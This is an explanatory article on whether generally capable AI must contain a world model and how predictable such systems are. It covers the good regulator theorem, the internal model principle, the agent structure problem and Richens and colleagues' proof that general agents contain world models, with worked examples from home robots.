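# Whether general AI needs a world model like a person's, and how predictable such a system would be

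## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence (AI), a world model is information inside a system that is enough to predict how the system's environment will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Engineers build such models into robots and game-playing programs, and makers of video generators now use the term too. A general AI is one that could do most of the tasks a person can. Researchers disagree about whether it would need to contain a world model, whether that model would have to resemble a person's, and how well anyone could predict what the system would do.

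People often run these disagreements together. A familiar chain of thought is that a machine able to do anything must understand the world, so it must understand itself and have aims of its own, so nobody can tell what it will do. (An optimist ends the chain differently: so it will behave much as people do.) Every "so" in that chain needs an argument. Taken apart, it contains three claims:

- The model claim: any generally capable system must contain a world model.
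- The self claim: a world model good enough for general ability must be agent-like, with a self in it that has goals, as a person's has.
- The predictability claim: people could predict how a generally capable system would behave. Plenty of writers assert the opposite.

As stated here, the self claim is only about what a world model must contain if a system has one, not whether every capable system has one.

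The model claim could be true even if the other claims are false. In that case, any household robot that can do every chore a person can would have to carry information about what happens to a wine glass when a gripper closes too hard, or to a wool jumper in a hot wash. That information need not include a self, because the goal can arrive as a typed instruction and the model can treat the robot's arm as one more moving object. The robot need not be predictable either. A slightly different camera image might lead it to clear the table in a quite different way, and sometimes to break a plate.

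Suppose that only the self claim is true. Some robots do every chore on trained reflexes, with no model of the house. Manufacturers that do use a model cannot get it to work until it includes the robot's own battery, reach and unfinished errands, because the robot moves most of the objects in the house. Owners still cannot predict what their robots will do next. Or suppose that only the predictability claim is true. One maker's robot runs on reflexes, and a rival's runs on a model of the house that leaves out the robot itself. Both do all the chores, and the owner of either can say with confidence that the dishes will be clean by eight. These cases show that the claims are logically independent, but they are not evidence about which of them is true.

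### Agents, environments and policies

An agent is a system that chooses actions in response to what it observes, in a way that tends to bring about some outcomes rather than others. This definition is deliberately undemanding and concerns only behaviour, so a machine with very simple internals can meet it. *Don't Fear the Robot* (Jones, 2020) describes one such machine, the first Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that Jones co-invented and that went on sale in 2002. It had two core routines. One constantly sent the motors a command to drive forward. The other monitored the bumper and, after a collision on one side, sent a command to spin toward the other. When both routines sent commands at once, the bumper routine took priority. Sensors that could track the robot's position would have added more than $1,000 to the cost, so it cleaned without any record of where it was.

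*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a system that acts is an agent only if its action is organised around an aim. Applying this definition to a Roomba means deciding whether the Roomba has an aim or only its designers had one, which the behavioural definition does not require.

The environment is whatever the agent acts on. Mathematically, it consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a table of transition probabilities, where P(s'|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s' if the agent takes action a in state s. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use this set-up in *General agents contain world models* and call it a "controlled Markov process". "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The table contains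 no goals or rewards.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action, given what it has observed and any goal it has been given. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a|h,g), the probability of action a given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g. A rule that always gives the same action for the same history and task is a special case. The history matters because an agent seldom sees the whole state. For example, a kitchen robot's camera doesn't show what is behind the cupboard doors.

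### World models in the strict sense and the loose ones

Richens and colleagues use a strict definition, in which a world model is any approximation of the transition probabilities whose error stays within some bound ε, that is, |P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)| ≤ ε, where P̂ is the model's estimate.

In a Markov environment, a system that can predict one step ahead can chain those predictions to predict any number of steps ahead. Suppose a cup stands in the middle of a shelf. One push moves it to the edge with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in place. A push from the edge sends it to the floor with probability 0.9, and a single push from the middle never does. The chance that two pushes put the cup on the floor is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72. A model that used 0.75 instead of 0.8 would give 0.675, which is accurate enough for deciding not to push.

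A state representation is an internal record of how things are now. It is less than a world model because it need not include how things will change. A robot with a perfect list of where every cup stands has a state representation, but it has no world model if it has no information about what a push would do. Some research papers use "world model" for both, but Richens and colleagues explicitly exclude the weaker usage.

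The psychologist Kenneth Craik described this idea in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He proposed that thought works by imitating external processes, much as Kelvin's tide predictor, a device of pulleys and levers, imitates the tide without looking like it. If an organism carried in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality "and of its own possible actions", he wrote, it could try out alternatives and react to future situations before they arose.

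Today the term covers a good deal more than Craik's idea, and *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found no universally accepted definition. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from a company that generates 3D environments, sorts the systems that go by the name according to what they put out:

- Renderers produce images for people to look at. A generated drone shot of a city can be flawless from above, though the buildings would fall apart if a viewer tried to drive between them.
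- Simulators produce states, with geometry and physics that other programs can compute on.
- Planners produce actions.

Under the strict definition, a simulator that responds to actions is a world model, a renderer may or may not contain one, and a planner is a policy. The survey similarly distinguishes predictive world models, which forecast future states given actions, from generative simulators, which produce realistic sensory data but may not allow control.

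Others classify world models by purpose. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes models meant for understanding the present situation from models meant for predicting how it will change, and treats understanding as primary. It defines a world model as a compressed model of physical state transitions, built with finite computing resources, so its definition covers only the physical world. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) grades systems by whether they support local prediction, simulation good enough to base decisions on, or revision in light of evidence. Because "world model" has so many senses, two people can disagree over the model claim while agreeing on every fact about how a machine works.

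### Model-free agents, model-based agents and models of the self

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, can be model-based or model-free. A model-based agent chooses actions using a model of its environment, which it may have learned, for example by simulating several actions and comparing the results. A model-free agent learns how to act without a component built to predict the environment.

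Home robots use both designs. Many systems go straight from a camera image and an instruction to movements. The robot company 1X (2026) took the other route with its humanoid, NEO. A video generator produces a clip of NEO carrying out the instruction, a second network computes the movements that would lead from each frame to the next, and the robot performs them. The generator is not quite a world model in the strict sense, because it takes a text instruction and shows the intended future, whereas a table of transition probabilities gives the consequences of any action, including bad ones.

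"Model-free" describes how engineers built an agent. The finished agent may still hold the information a world model would contain, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns this possibility. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) use the term purely for behaviour. In their usage, an agent made from a language model, the kind of text-predicting network behind chatbots, shows model-free behaviour when it repeats a failed call to a software tool, and model-based behaviour when it detects the type of error and switches strategy.

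A self-model is the part of a world model that represents the system itself, including its body, abilities, goals or likely choices. Few systems represent all of these. In Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves*, a robot learned the shape and motion of its own body from a short video taken with one ordinary camera, and could then detect a simulated bend in its arm and adjust its movements. That self-model covers only the body. Upreti and colleagues go further by including an agent's capabilities and limits in its world model, but they leave out its goals. Craik's phrase about possible actions also leaves out goals.

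The self claim needs more than any of these, because it requires the model to represent a self with goals. Pursuing a goal is not enough, since a chess program can play to win even if its model of the board represents neither the program nor its goal of winning.

### What one might predict, and about which system

"Predictable" is ambiguous too. One might predict an agent's exact next action, the outcome of its actions, or its disposition, meaning how it tends to behave across many situations.

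A system's outcome can be predictable even when its individual actions are not. The first Roomba took a haphazard path that few owners could have drawn in advance, but given enough time it covered the floor. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the forum LessWrong named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, describes the same pattern in a far more capable machine, the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee each of its moves, because anyone who could would be able to play as well as it did, but they had good reason to expect it to steer towards winning positions. Actions can also be easier to predict than outcomes. When the Roomba's left bumper switch closes, its next action is certain, but whether the hall gets cleaned still depends on whether someone has shut the door.

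Evaluators of AI systems have recently started calling dispositions "propensities". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. It lists 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two differ mathematically, since more of a capability never hurts, while a propensity can be too strong or too weak for the task.

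Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the chance at $500. Both get less on average than the $30 option pays, though both may be able to calculate the averages. The chance of success is therefore high only within a middle range of risk aversion.

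A disposition is also harder to observe than an action or an outcome. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that more than one disposition could produce the same outputs in a sample of conditions. Two household robots might handle glasses with equal care during a month of tests, one because it handles everything carefully and the other because the owner was always in the room.

It matters whether a prediction is about one system or a whole design. A single system can vary from run to run, because its policy or its environment may involve chance. 1X's robot NEO, using one generated clip per attempt, succeeded 30% of the time when instructed to pull a tissue from a box. Some clips showed it picking up the whole box instead.

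Individual variation means differences in behaviour between systems that share a design, caused by chance in training, different data or different experience. In a small example, 1X compared three versions of its model: the full one, one trained without first-person video of people doing tasks, and one trained without that video or detailed captions. Each had 30 attempts at each task on the same robot. All three did about equally well at grabbing a bag of chips, a task like those in their robot training data, but only the full version ever succeeded at scrubbing a dish.

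That comparison covers differences in data, but not how much two copies would differ if only the random seed changed. The seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Thirty attempts is also a small sample. A robot that succeeds half the time could easily succeed 12 times in one batch of 30 and 18 times in the next, so chance variation between batches can be mistaken for a difference between systems.

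A new instruction can also change behaviour without changing the system, because the instruction is one of the policy's inputs. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, for example, used prompts to push language models towards caution or recklessness.

### Who holds which view

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not need an explicit representation of the world. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that an agent with a body must represent itself as part of the world it models.

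Yann LeCun puts a predictive world model at the centre of his proposed architecture for autonomous machines, while Pei Wang starts by defining intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Firms that build simulators, such as World Labs, assume that a world model can exist without an agent. Tiling agents theory studies how a system could justifiably trust a successor whose exact actions it cannot foresee. Researchers in this field want the design of advanced AI to be based on formal definitions and proofs.

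*Vingean uncertainty* represents the view that as a system grows more capable, its outcomes become easier to predict than its actions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues hold that a system's measured propensities and its capabilities together predict its behaviour better than either does alone.

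## Whether acting like an agent requires being built like one

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) was an early attempt to prove the model claim, but its proof supports a much weaker conclusion than the one in its title. The paper came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. A regulator is anything that keeps outcomes within bounds despite disturbances. The paper's examples include an airport control tower coping with snow and a hunter's brain adjusting the aim as a pheasant flies past. If the title were true, anyone who built a good regulator would have built a model, deliberately or not, and a successful brain would have to contain one. People still cite the paper's result, known as the good regulator theorem, for that conclusion.

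### What Conant and Ashby proved

The proof uses three variables. S is the disturbance, or strictly the state that the disturbance puts the system in, and each value of S has a fixed probability. R is the regulator's action. Z is the outcome, which depends on R and S and nothing else. The regulator's policy is a set of probabilities P(R|S), one for each action given each disturbance. Conant and Ashby count a policy as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

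H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Only consistency matters on this measure, so a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F does very well. Harwood (2024) borrows this example from an earlier primer in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

For example, some papers might be lying on a desk by a window. The weather is the disturbance, the position of the window is the action, and the table lists the outcome for each combination of the two.

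| Window | Calm | Breeze | Gale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | papers stay | papers shift | papers scatter |
| Ajar | papers stay | papers stay | papers shift |
| Shut | papers stay | papers stay | papers stay |

Suppose the three kinds of weather are equally likely. One possible regulator shuts the window in calm and breezy weather, but in a gale it either shuts the window or leaves it ajar, with equal probability. The papers then stay put with probability 5/6 and shift with probability 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers entropy. The regulator can therefore do better by shutting the window in every gale, which reduces the entropy to zero.

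The general proof works the same way. If a regulator sometimes produced different outcomes for the same disturbance, shifting probability towards the likelier outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator uses for a given disturbance must therefore lead to the same outcome. It could still choose at random between opening and shutting the window in calm weather, because the papers stay put either way. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as unnecessary complexity and remove it by always taking the same one of the equivalent actions. The regulator then follows a deterministic map from S to R, which assigns exactly one action to each disturbance, and "model" in the theorem means only this map.

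Six such rules keep the papers in place in all weathers. One opens the window when it is calm, leaves it ajar in a breeze and shuts it in a gale, so a passer-by could tell the weather from the window. Another always keeps it shut. That rule is also a deterministic map, so it counts as a model of the weather even though it carries no information about the weather. A window that could not open would work just as well. By most ordinary standards, this rule is the simplest of the six. Harwood does not think it sensible to call a constant regulator a model, and Richens and colleagues likewise reject a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of one.

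*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out another gap in the proof. Conant and Ashby describe a regulator that receives information about the disturbance, but their mathematics gives it the system's state directly. A device that copied its input to its output could then qualify as a model without working anything out.

The set-up also fits some ordinary regulators badly. A room thermostat measures the temperature it controls and corrects any error, whereas the theorem's regulator, R, never receives the outcome, Z. Conant and Ashby knew about control by error but thought it inferior, because something has to go wrong before the regulator acts. They contrasted it with a cow's response to a blast of cold air. Nerves in the cow's skin detect the cold and trigger a response before its blood cools. They were right that error control cannot be perfect, but many machines are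 useful without perfect control.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle, in which the "model" at least changes over time. Francis and Wonham published it in 1976, and Wonham later gave it an abstract form. In that form, as Harwood explains in *The Internal Model Principle*, a controller and its environment evolve together, step by step, under a fixed rule. The controller succeeds if their joint state, once inside a set of good states, never leaves it.

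The result rests mainly on two assumptions. The first is that while control is succeeding, the controller gets no error signal, so its next state depends only on its present one. The second is that anyone who knew the rules and watched the controller's states for long enough could work out which joint state the pair had started in. The controller's present state therefore determines all its later states, and that sequence identifies the joint state, so each joint state in which the system remains corresponds to a different controller state. The controller's states also follow one another in step with those of the whole system.

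A motorised telescope following a star, for example, must keep turning as fast as the sky appears to turn, even when the star is centred and there is no error to correct. Its clockwork therefore has to reproduce that motion.

The clockwork improves on a map from disturbances to actions because it carries information about how something changes. It is still less than a world model in the strict sense, because it covers only the course of events in which tracking succeeds and contains nothing about what would follow from a different action. The assumption about error signals is also a strong one. A robot clearing a table, for example, receives new camera images all the time, even when it is doing well.

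In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani objects that this principle and the good regulator theorem both define a model so loosely that systems without one count as having one. Thobani argues that a model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, in a form the agent can use.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth gives the regulator an observation X, which may reveal the state S only in part, and changes its goal from low entropy to high expected utility, the average of a score for how good the outcome is. The best action now depends on X only through the posterior P(S|X), the probability of each possible state given X. If two observations give the same posterior, they pose the same decision problem, and a regulator without needless variation responds to both the same way. Harwood proves a matching result for entropy in *A Generalization of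 the Good Regulator Theorem*.

Such a regulator behaves as if it first calculated a posterior and then discarded the observation. Harwood stresses that this is a fact about behaviour. Any internal arrangement that produces the same actions is compatible with it.

To study the regulator's internal structure, Wentworth splits the decision into two stages. The regulator first receives X and stores some information about it, which Wentworth calls M. A later signal, Y, determines which task the regulator faces. By then X is no longer available, so the regulator must act on M and Y alone. Because storing information uses resources, M must be as small as possible without making any decision worse.

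For example, suppose a home robot sees the sky only at breakfast and gets its instructions at noon. The sky may be clear, grey, hazy or black, and the chance of afternoon rain is then 20%, 60%, 60% or 90%, respectively. If the robot's only possible task is to decide whether to bring in the washing, which is worth doing when rain is more likely than not, it needs to remember only whether the sky was clear. If it may also have to decide whether to call off a barbecue, which is worth doing only when the chance of rain is above 75%, it must also remember whether the sky was black. No task that depends only on the rain requires it to tell grey from hazy, so the smallest adequate memory has three values, one for each chance of rain.

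The general argument requires a set of tasks rich enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one task has a different best action. M must then differ whenever the posteriors differ. M must also be the same whenever the posteriors are the same, because storing any further distinctions would waste space. M therefore corresponds exactly to the posterior, although the regulator can encode it in any way, for example as three colours or three percentages.

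Unlike the original, this version constrains what the regulator's memory, M, must contain. It applies only if the regulator makes perfectly optimal decisions, stores no unnecessary information and faces a suitably varied set of tasks. Under those conditions, the regulator must store a posterior about S. If S is only the present state of the world, M represents that state under uncertainty. M is a world model only if S also includes facts about how the world works. The theorem doesn't specify how the regulator computes the posterior, such as how it gets from a grey sky to a 60% chance of rain.

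Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that an agent that decides well enough must remember certain differences between histories, even if its decisions are imperfect and it stores more than it needs. Imagine an agent that must bet on whether some event will happen. After one history of observations the chance is 80%, and after another, which ended with the same observation, it is 20%. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way, and on average it wins half the time. An agent that could tell the histories apart would win 80% of the time. The shortfall is 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 37.5% of the best possible success rate. If an agent falls short by less than that, its memory must differ between the two histories.

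Nayebi has to exclude tests in which one answer is nearly always right, because an agent could pass them by always giving that answer. The theorem also applies only to distinctions that the tests use, so an agent that never has to bet on rain doesn't need to remember anything about the sky. To achieve low regret, an agent must therefore store certain information, and it must store more when the tests are more varied. But its memory can hold all of this information without being divided into a model, a goal and a planner.

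### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Researchers in artificial life, who build simple creatures in software and hardware, have made many machines that perform their tasks with no apparent model. These look like counterexamples to Conant and Ashby's theorem. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers such machines, but what counts as the model then depends partly on interpretation.

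In their set-up, an agent and its environment each have a state, and each affects the other in discrete steps with no randomness. An observer decides which combinations of the two states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some group of good combinations that the pair never leaves once in it.

In a simple example, a heater warms a room by 1°C per step when it is on, and the room cools by 1°C per step when it is off. The heater switches off when the room reaches 21°C and on again at 19°C. If it starts on at 19°C, the system moves to on at 20°C, off at 21°C, off at 20°C, and then back to the start. An observer can interpret "on" as a belief that the room is at 19 or 20°C, and "off" as a belief that it is at 20 or 21°C.

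The beliefs even update properly. Someone who knew only that the heater was on and the room was at 19 or 20 degrees would expect 20 or 21 one step later. If the sensor then read 21, they would conclude that the room was at 21. The heater's new state, "off", stands for 20 or 21, which is less precise but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting, as long as a belief never rules out a state that the evidence leaves open.

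An observer can provably interpret any good regulator as holding beliefs about its environment according to which its goal is always met. The converse also holds. The proof is short because the beliefs are already contained in the list of combined states that the regulator and its environment never leave. With a thermostat, for example, the observer can find what "on" stands for by looking up every room temperature paired with it in the list.

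The theorem covers agents that see only part of their environment and agents whose goals concern their own state, such as an animal regulating its body temperature. But the beliefs it lets an observer attribute to an agent can be trivial. A doorstop holding a door open has only one state, so an observer can attribute to it only one unchanging belief, that the door is somewhere in the good set. At the other extreme, a detective changes their beliefs by ruling out suspects one by one. Virgo and colleagues conclude that their theorem gives engineers no reason to start by building a model, whereas Conant and Ashby thought theirs did.

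The observer is also free to choose where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which group of good combinations to use. These choices affect which beliefs the observer attributes to the agent. In the heater's case, the observer supplies the rule that heating adds a degree per step, while the heater holds only one bit, on or off. The heater's dynamics do make the interpretation possible, but that is much less than containing the room's transition probabilities.

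### The agent-like structure problem

Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Dovetail Research, a group that works on the theory of agents, calls this a "pre-formal conjecture" in *Agent structure problem*, because nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to prove or refute.

In 2022, Wentworth restated the question as whether a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states must contain a world model and a search process. "Robustly" rules out luck and brittle tricks. For example, a program that exploits one security hole might take over many computers, but only until someone patches the hole. Wentworth also wants the search process to be a distinct part of the system that takes in a problem, returns a plan, and interacts with the rest in no other way. The original good regulator theorem does not help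 show that a system has this structure, because it establishes only that one regulator behaves like another.

A giant lookup table could act like an agent without being built like one. Such a table could be written for any successful agent, listing every sequence of observations the agent could receive and the action it would take after each. A machine that read its actions off the table would behave exactly like the agent, however sophisticated the agent was, without doing any modelling or searching.

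A lookup table that acts like an agent needs a row for every observation sequence, so its size grows exponentially with time (Altair 2024, *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*). With ten possible observations at each step, the sequences of 80 steps alone would take up 10^80 rows, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Altair proposes considering only policies whose descriptions are shorter than some limit. Any such policy that matches a good table must exploit regularities in it, and Altair hopes that agent structure is what makes this compression possible.

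In Altair's loose formalism, each policy runs in many environments, and policies that perform badly or take too long to describe are discarded. Altair would like a theorem that gives the least agent structure a policy could have, based on the length of its description, how long it ran and how far it fell short of ideal performance. Ideally, that minimum would rise as the running time grew, the shortfall shrank and the limit on description length tightened. The limit must still allow at least one real agent, because very short programs cannot do much. Altair does not call this a conjecture yet, because "amount of agent structure" has no definition, and says that a disproof would be as exciting as a proof.

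A size limit does not settle the matter, because a short rule need not be an agent either. In Altair's own example, a maze without loops, anything that keeps to the left-hand wall will eventually get out, with no map and no planning. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that because a large enough table is impossible, any function that always selects the best action must contain a structure that predicts the outcome of each action. That impossibility is not enough to support the conclusion, since wall-following fits in one sentence and predicts nothing. The paper makes a stronger point that a table copes poorly with inputs and goals it has not met before. Wall-following also fails once the maze has loops and the goal is somewhere inside. The conjecture therefore depends on environments varied enough that every simple rule fails, and nobody has specified how varied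 that is.

### A first proof about structure

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (Cross, 2026), which came out of work in a Dovetail fellowship, gives a small proof of the kind needed here. Cross models a policy as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. The environment grows in layers, each adding new situations and goals. Cross defines a policy as more robust the faster its expected total of successes grows as layers are added.

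A finite lookup table does badly on this measure because it needs a default action for anything not on its list, which includes nearly everything as the environment grows. If a table handles 1,000 goals perfectly and its default action succeeds at 1% of the rest, it achieves 10,990 out of a million goals, while a policy that succeeds half the time achieves 500,000. As the environment keeps growing, the table ends up no more robust than a machine that always takes the default action.

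A policy that is more robust than every constant policy must choose at least two different actions for infinitely many inputs each, so it cannot be equivalent to a finite lookup table. A finite automaton can do this only by revisiting states, so it must contain at least two separate loops, one for each of those actions.

This is a very modest fact about a machine's internal structure, derived from its behaviour and the assumption that it is a finite automaton. The rule "Turn if the last signal came from the bumper, otherwise drive forward" has two such loops, yet it needs no more than the first Roomba's reflexes. Cross says the loops are a long way from agent structure. Getting from these loops to a world model would take stronger assumptions about the environment, and perhaps a more powerful kind of machine.

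### Storing plans instead of planning

Trained systems raise a harder problem than lookup tables, because they can generalise well without planning anything. The planning may have happened earlier, with only its results kept. For example, engineers can train a network to copy the moves of a chess program that searches many moves ahead, then use the network without the search program. The network might have learned to search internally, but researchers can find that out only by examining its internal workings. Similarly, the digger wasp *Sphex* inherits a routine that evolved through natural selection, and it responds to the same stimulus with that routine every time.

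The longer form of Garrabrant's original question allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to someone's attention. A lookup table that plays superb chess would then not be a counterexample, since something agent-like probably had to fill it in. This makes the conjecture easier to believe but much less useful for predicting what a particular machine will do next. If the search took place during training and left only its results, the finished machine has no planner to work out a new strategy when the old one fails.

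A program could also have a world model and a planner that can't be separated. It might repeatedly draw one possible model of the world that fits the evidence, use it to improve its plan slightly, and then discard it. It would approach the same plan as a program with a permanent model and a separate planner, though it would generally need more computation. Its memory would never contain a complete world model.

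Whether storing plans is practical depends on how many situations and goals there are. Suppose a delivery robot works in a town with 1,000 junctions, each with four exits. Storing the best exit for every starting point and destination takes 999,000 entries, while a map of where each exit leads takes 4,000. If any one exit may be closed for repairs, the robot needs a separate set of directions for each possible closure, about four billion entries in all. With the map, it needs to correct only the entry for the closed exit.

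However, a system with a map must still search it for a route, which takes time at every decision. A system with plenty of memory and little time may do better with stored directions for its usual trips, and could keep a map for the rest. Limits on size therefore favour planning most strongly when the system has many goals and its circumstances keep changing. The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues also relies on a wide range of goals, but its conclusion is about the information an agent holds, however the agent is organised internally.

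## The proof that general agents contain world models

The strongest support for the claim that general agents contain world models is a theorem that Richens and colleagues proved in 2025. Suppose someone can give an agent any goal and see what it would do first. If the agent succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of goals, that person can work out the transition probabilities of its environment from its choices alone. The proof assumes nothing about how engineers built or trained the agent, but it does require a rather simple kind of environment.

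### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities stay the same over time, and some series of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent sees the complete state at every step and follows a deterministic policy, so it always makes the same first move for the same state and goal. These assumptions are standard in reinforcement learning theory, but a real kitchen violates most of them. Hinges wear out, the fridge door hides the milk, and a robot can't restore a broken plate.

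A simple goal is to reach one of a set of acceptable situations now, at the next step, or eventually. Larger goals put simple ones in a sequence, or combine several sequences, any one of which is enough to complete the goal. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

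The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible policy:

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (best possible chance of success)

If the best policy would get the machine repaired or reported 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of δ = 0.1 must do so at least 54% of the time. The same δ must hold for every goal of depth n or less. Because the agent is measured against the best possible policy, it is not penalized for failing at a task that no policy could achieve.

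Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 states that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P. For any depth above 1, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

### How to extract a probability

Suppose that a kitchen drawer sticks, and that one pull opens it with probability 0.7. Someone who doesn't know this number can extract it from a competent robot as follows:

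1. Give the robot a goal with two branches. On one branch, it must first turn left, then pull the closed drawer ten times and open it at most k times. On the other, it must first turn right, then pull the closed drawer ten times and open it more than k times.
2. Note which way the robot turns. There is no need to watch the pulls.
3. Ask again with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and find the smallest k for which the robot turns left.
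4. Divide that k by the number of pulls.

The turn has no effect on the drawer. It only commits the robot to one branch, and any two different actions would do.

The robot can always return to the closed drawer, because every state is reachable and there is no deadline. The best possible chance of success on each branch therefore depends only on the drawer, and equals the binomial probability of getting the number of successes that branch requires in ten independent tries.

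| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

An optimal robot switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, the true probability. The exact match is a coincidence, since any probability between about 0.645 and 0.741 would produce the same switch. The paper's pseudocode subtracts half a success before dividing, which gives 0.65 here. This correction matters less as the number of pulls grows.

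The robot need not be optimal. If it turned right at k = 7, its chance of success would be at most 0.38 when 0.62 was available, a shortfall of 38%. Every other wrong turn would produce a larger shortfall. A robot with a failure rate below 38% on these tests must therefore also switch at 7. One with a failure rate of 50% could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so its choices would still show that the drawer opens more often than not.

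Each pull adds two sub-goals to the sequence. The first is to reach the closed drawer and pull it, and the second is to get the required result. With the opening turn, ten pulls make a goal of depth 21, and N trials make a goal of depth 2N + 1. The goal is larger than its depth suggests, because each possible order of successes and failures is a separate sequence, and ten pulls have 1,024 possible orders.

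Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole table of transition probabilities. The agent needs to perform well only on these tests, which are a small fraction of all goals of the same depth.

### How accurate the model must be

For a transition with a probability of 0.7, the theorem limits the error as follows.

| Goal depth | Trials | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
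|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.48 | no limit |
| 21 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.046 |

A hundred times as many trials cuts the limit on the error to a tenth. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success at depth 2,001 has the same error limit as a perfect agent at depth 201. Richens and colleagues prove a tighter limit for small δ and many trials, the sum of a term that shrinks as δ/√n and one that shrinks as 1/n.

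The bound is much weaker for rare events. Suppose a glass breaks once in every thousand grips. At depth 201, with a failure rate of 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.0033, more than three times the probability of a break. A model in which the glass never breaks would satisfy the theorem. So an agent can be very competent in this sense and have no information about an accident its owner cares about a great deal. If an event is impossible, though, the extracted probability is exactly zero, because no agent with a failure rate below 1 can choose a branch that needs the event to happen.

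### Agents with only immediate goals

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero and sets no limit. Theorem 2 shows that agents need no model for goals they must achieve immediately after their first action, so a different method of proof would not help. Even a perfect agent for such goals need not have any information about the size of a transition probability.

Suppose the drawer has two handles and the robot's goal is to have the drawer open one step from now. The robot only has to pick the handle more likely to work. It would pull the left handle if the left and right handles had chances of 0.9 and 0.8, and also if they had chances of 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues' proof uses an environment where every action has the same effect. Any policy is then optimal for immediate goals, so an observer who sees only the policy cannot rule out any probability from 0 to 1.

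Longer tests reveal more because they compare combinations of outcomes. Whether to bet that the drawer will open more than seven times in ten tries, or at most seven, depends on how likely it is to open on each try, which an agent can't work out from a ranking of the handles alone.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour.

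The experiment used a simpler test, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. With the sticking drawer, for example, the probability of three openings in a row is 0.34, of one failure 0.30, and of four openings in a row 0.24. An optimal robot would therefore bet on three openings over one failure, but on one failure over four openings. From those two choices, an observer can infer that the drawer's probability of opening on a single try is between 0.68 and 0.72.

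Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the extraction still worked. In tests of depth 200, the mean error was 0.155 for agents trained for 500 steps and 0.031 for those trained for 10,000. The researchers also measured the greatest depth, n, at which each agent kept its average failure rate to 0.04. The error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), the same rate as in the theorem's bound.

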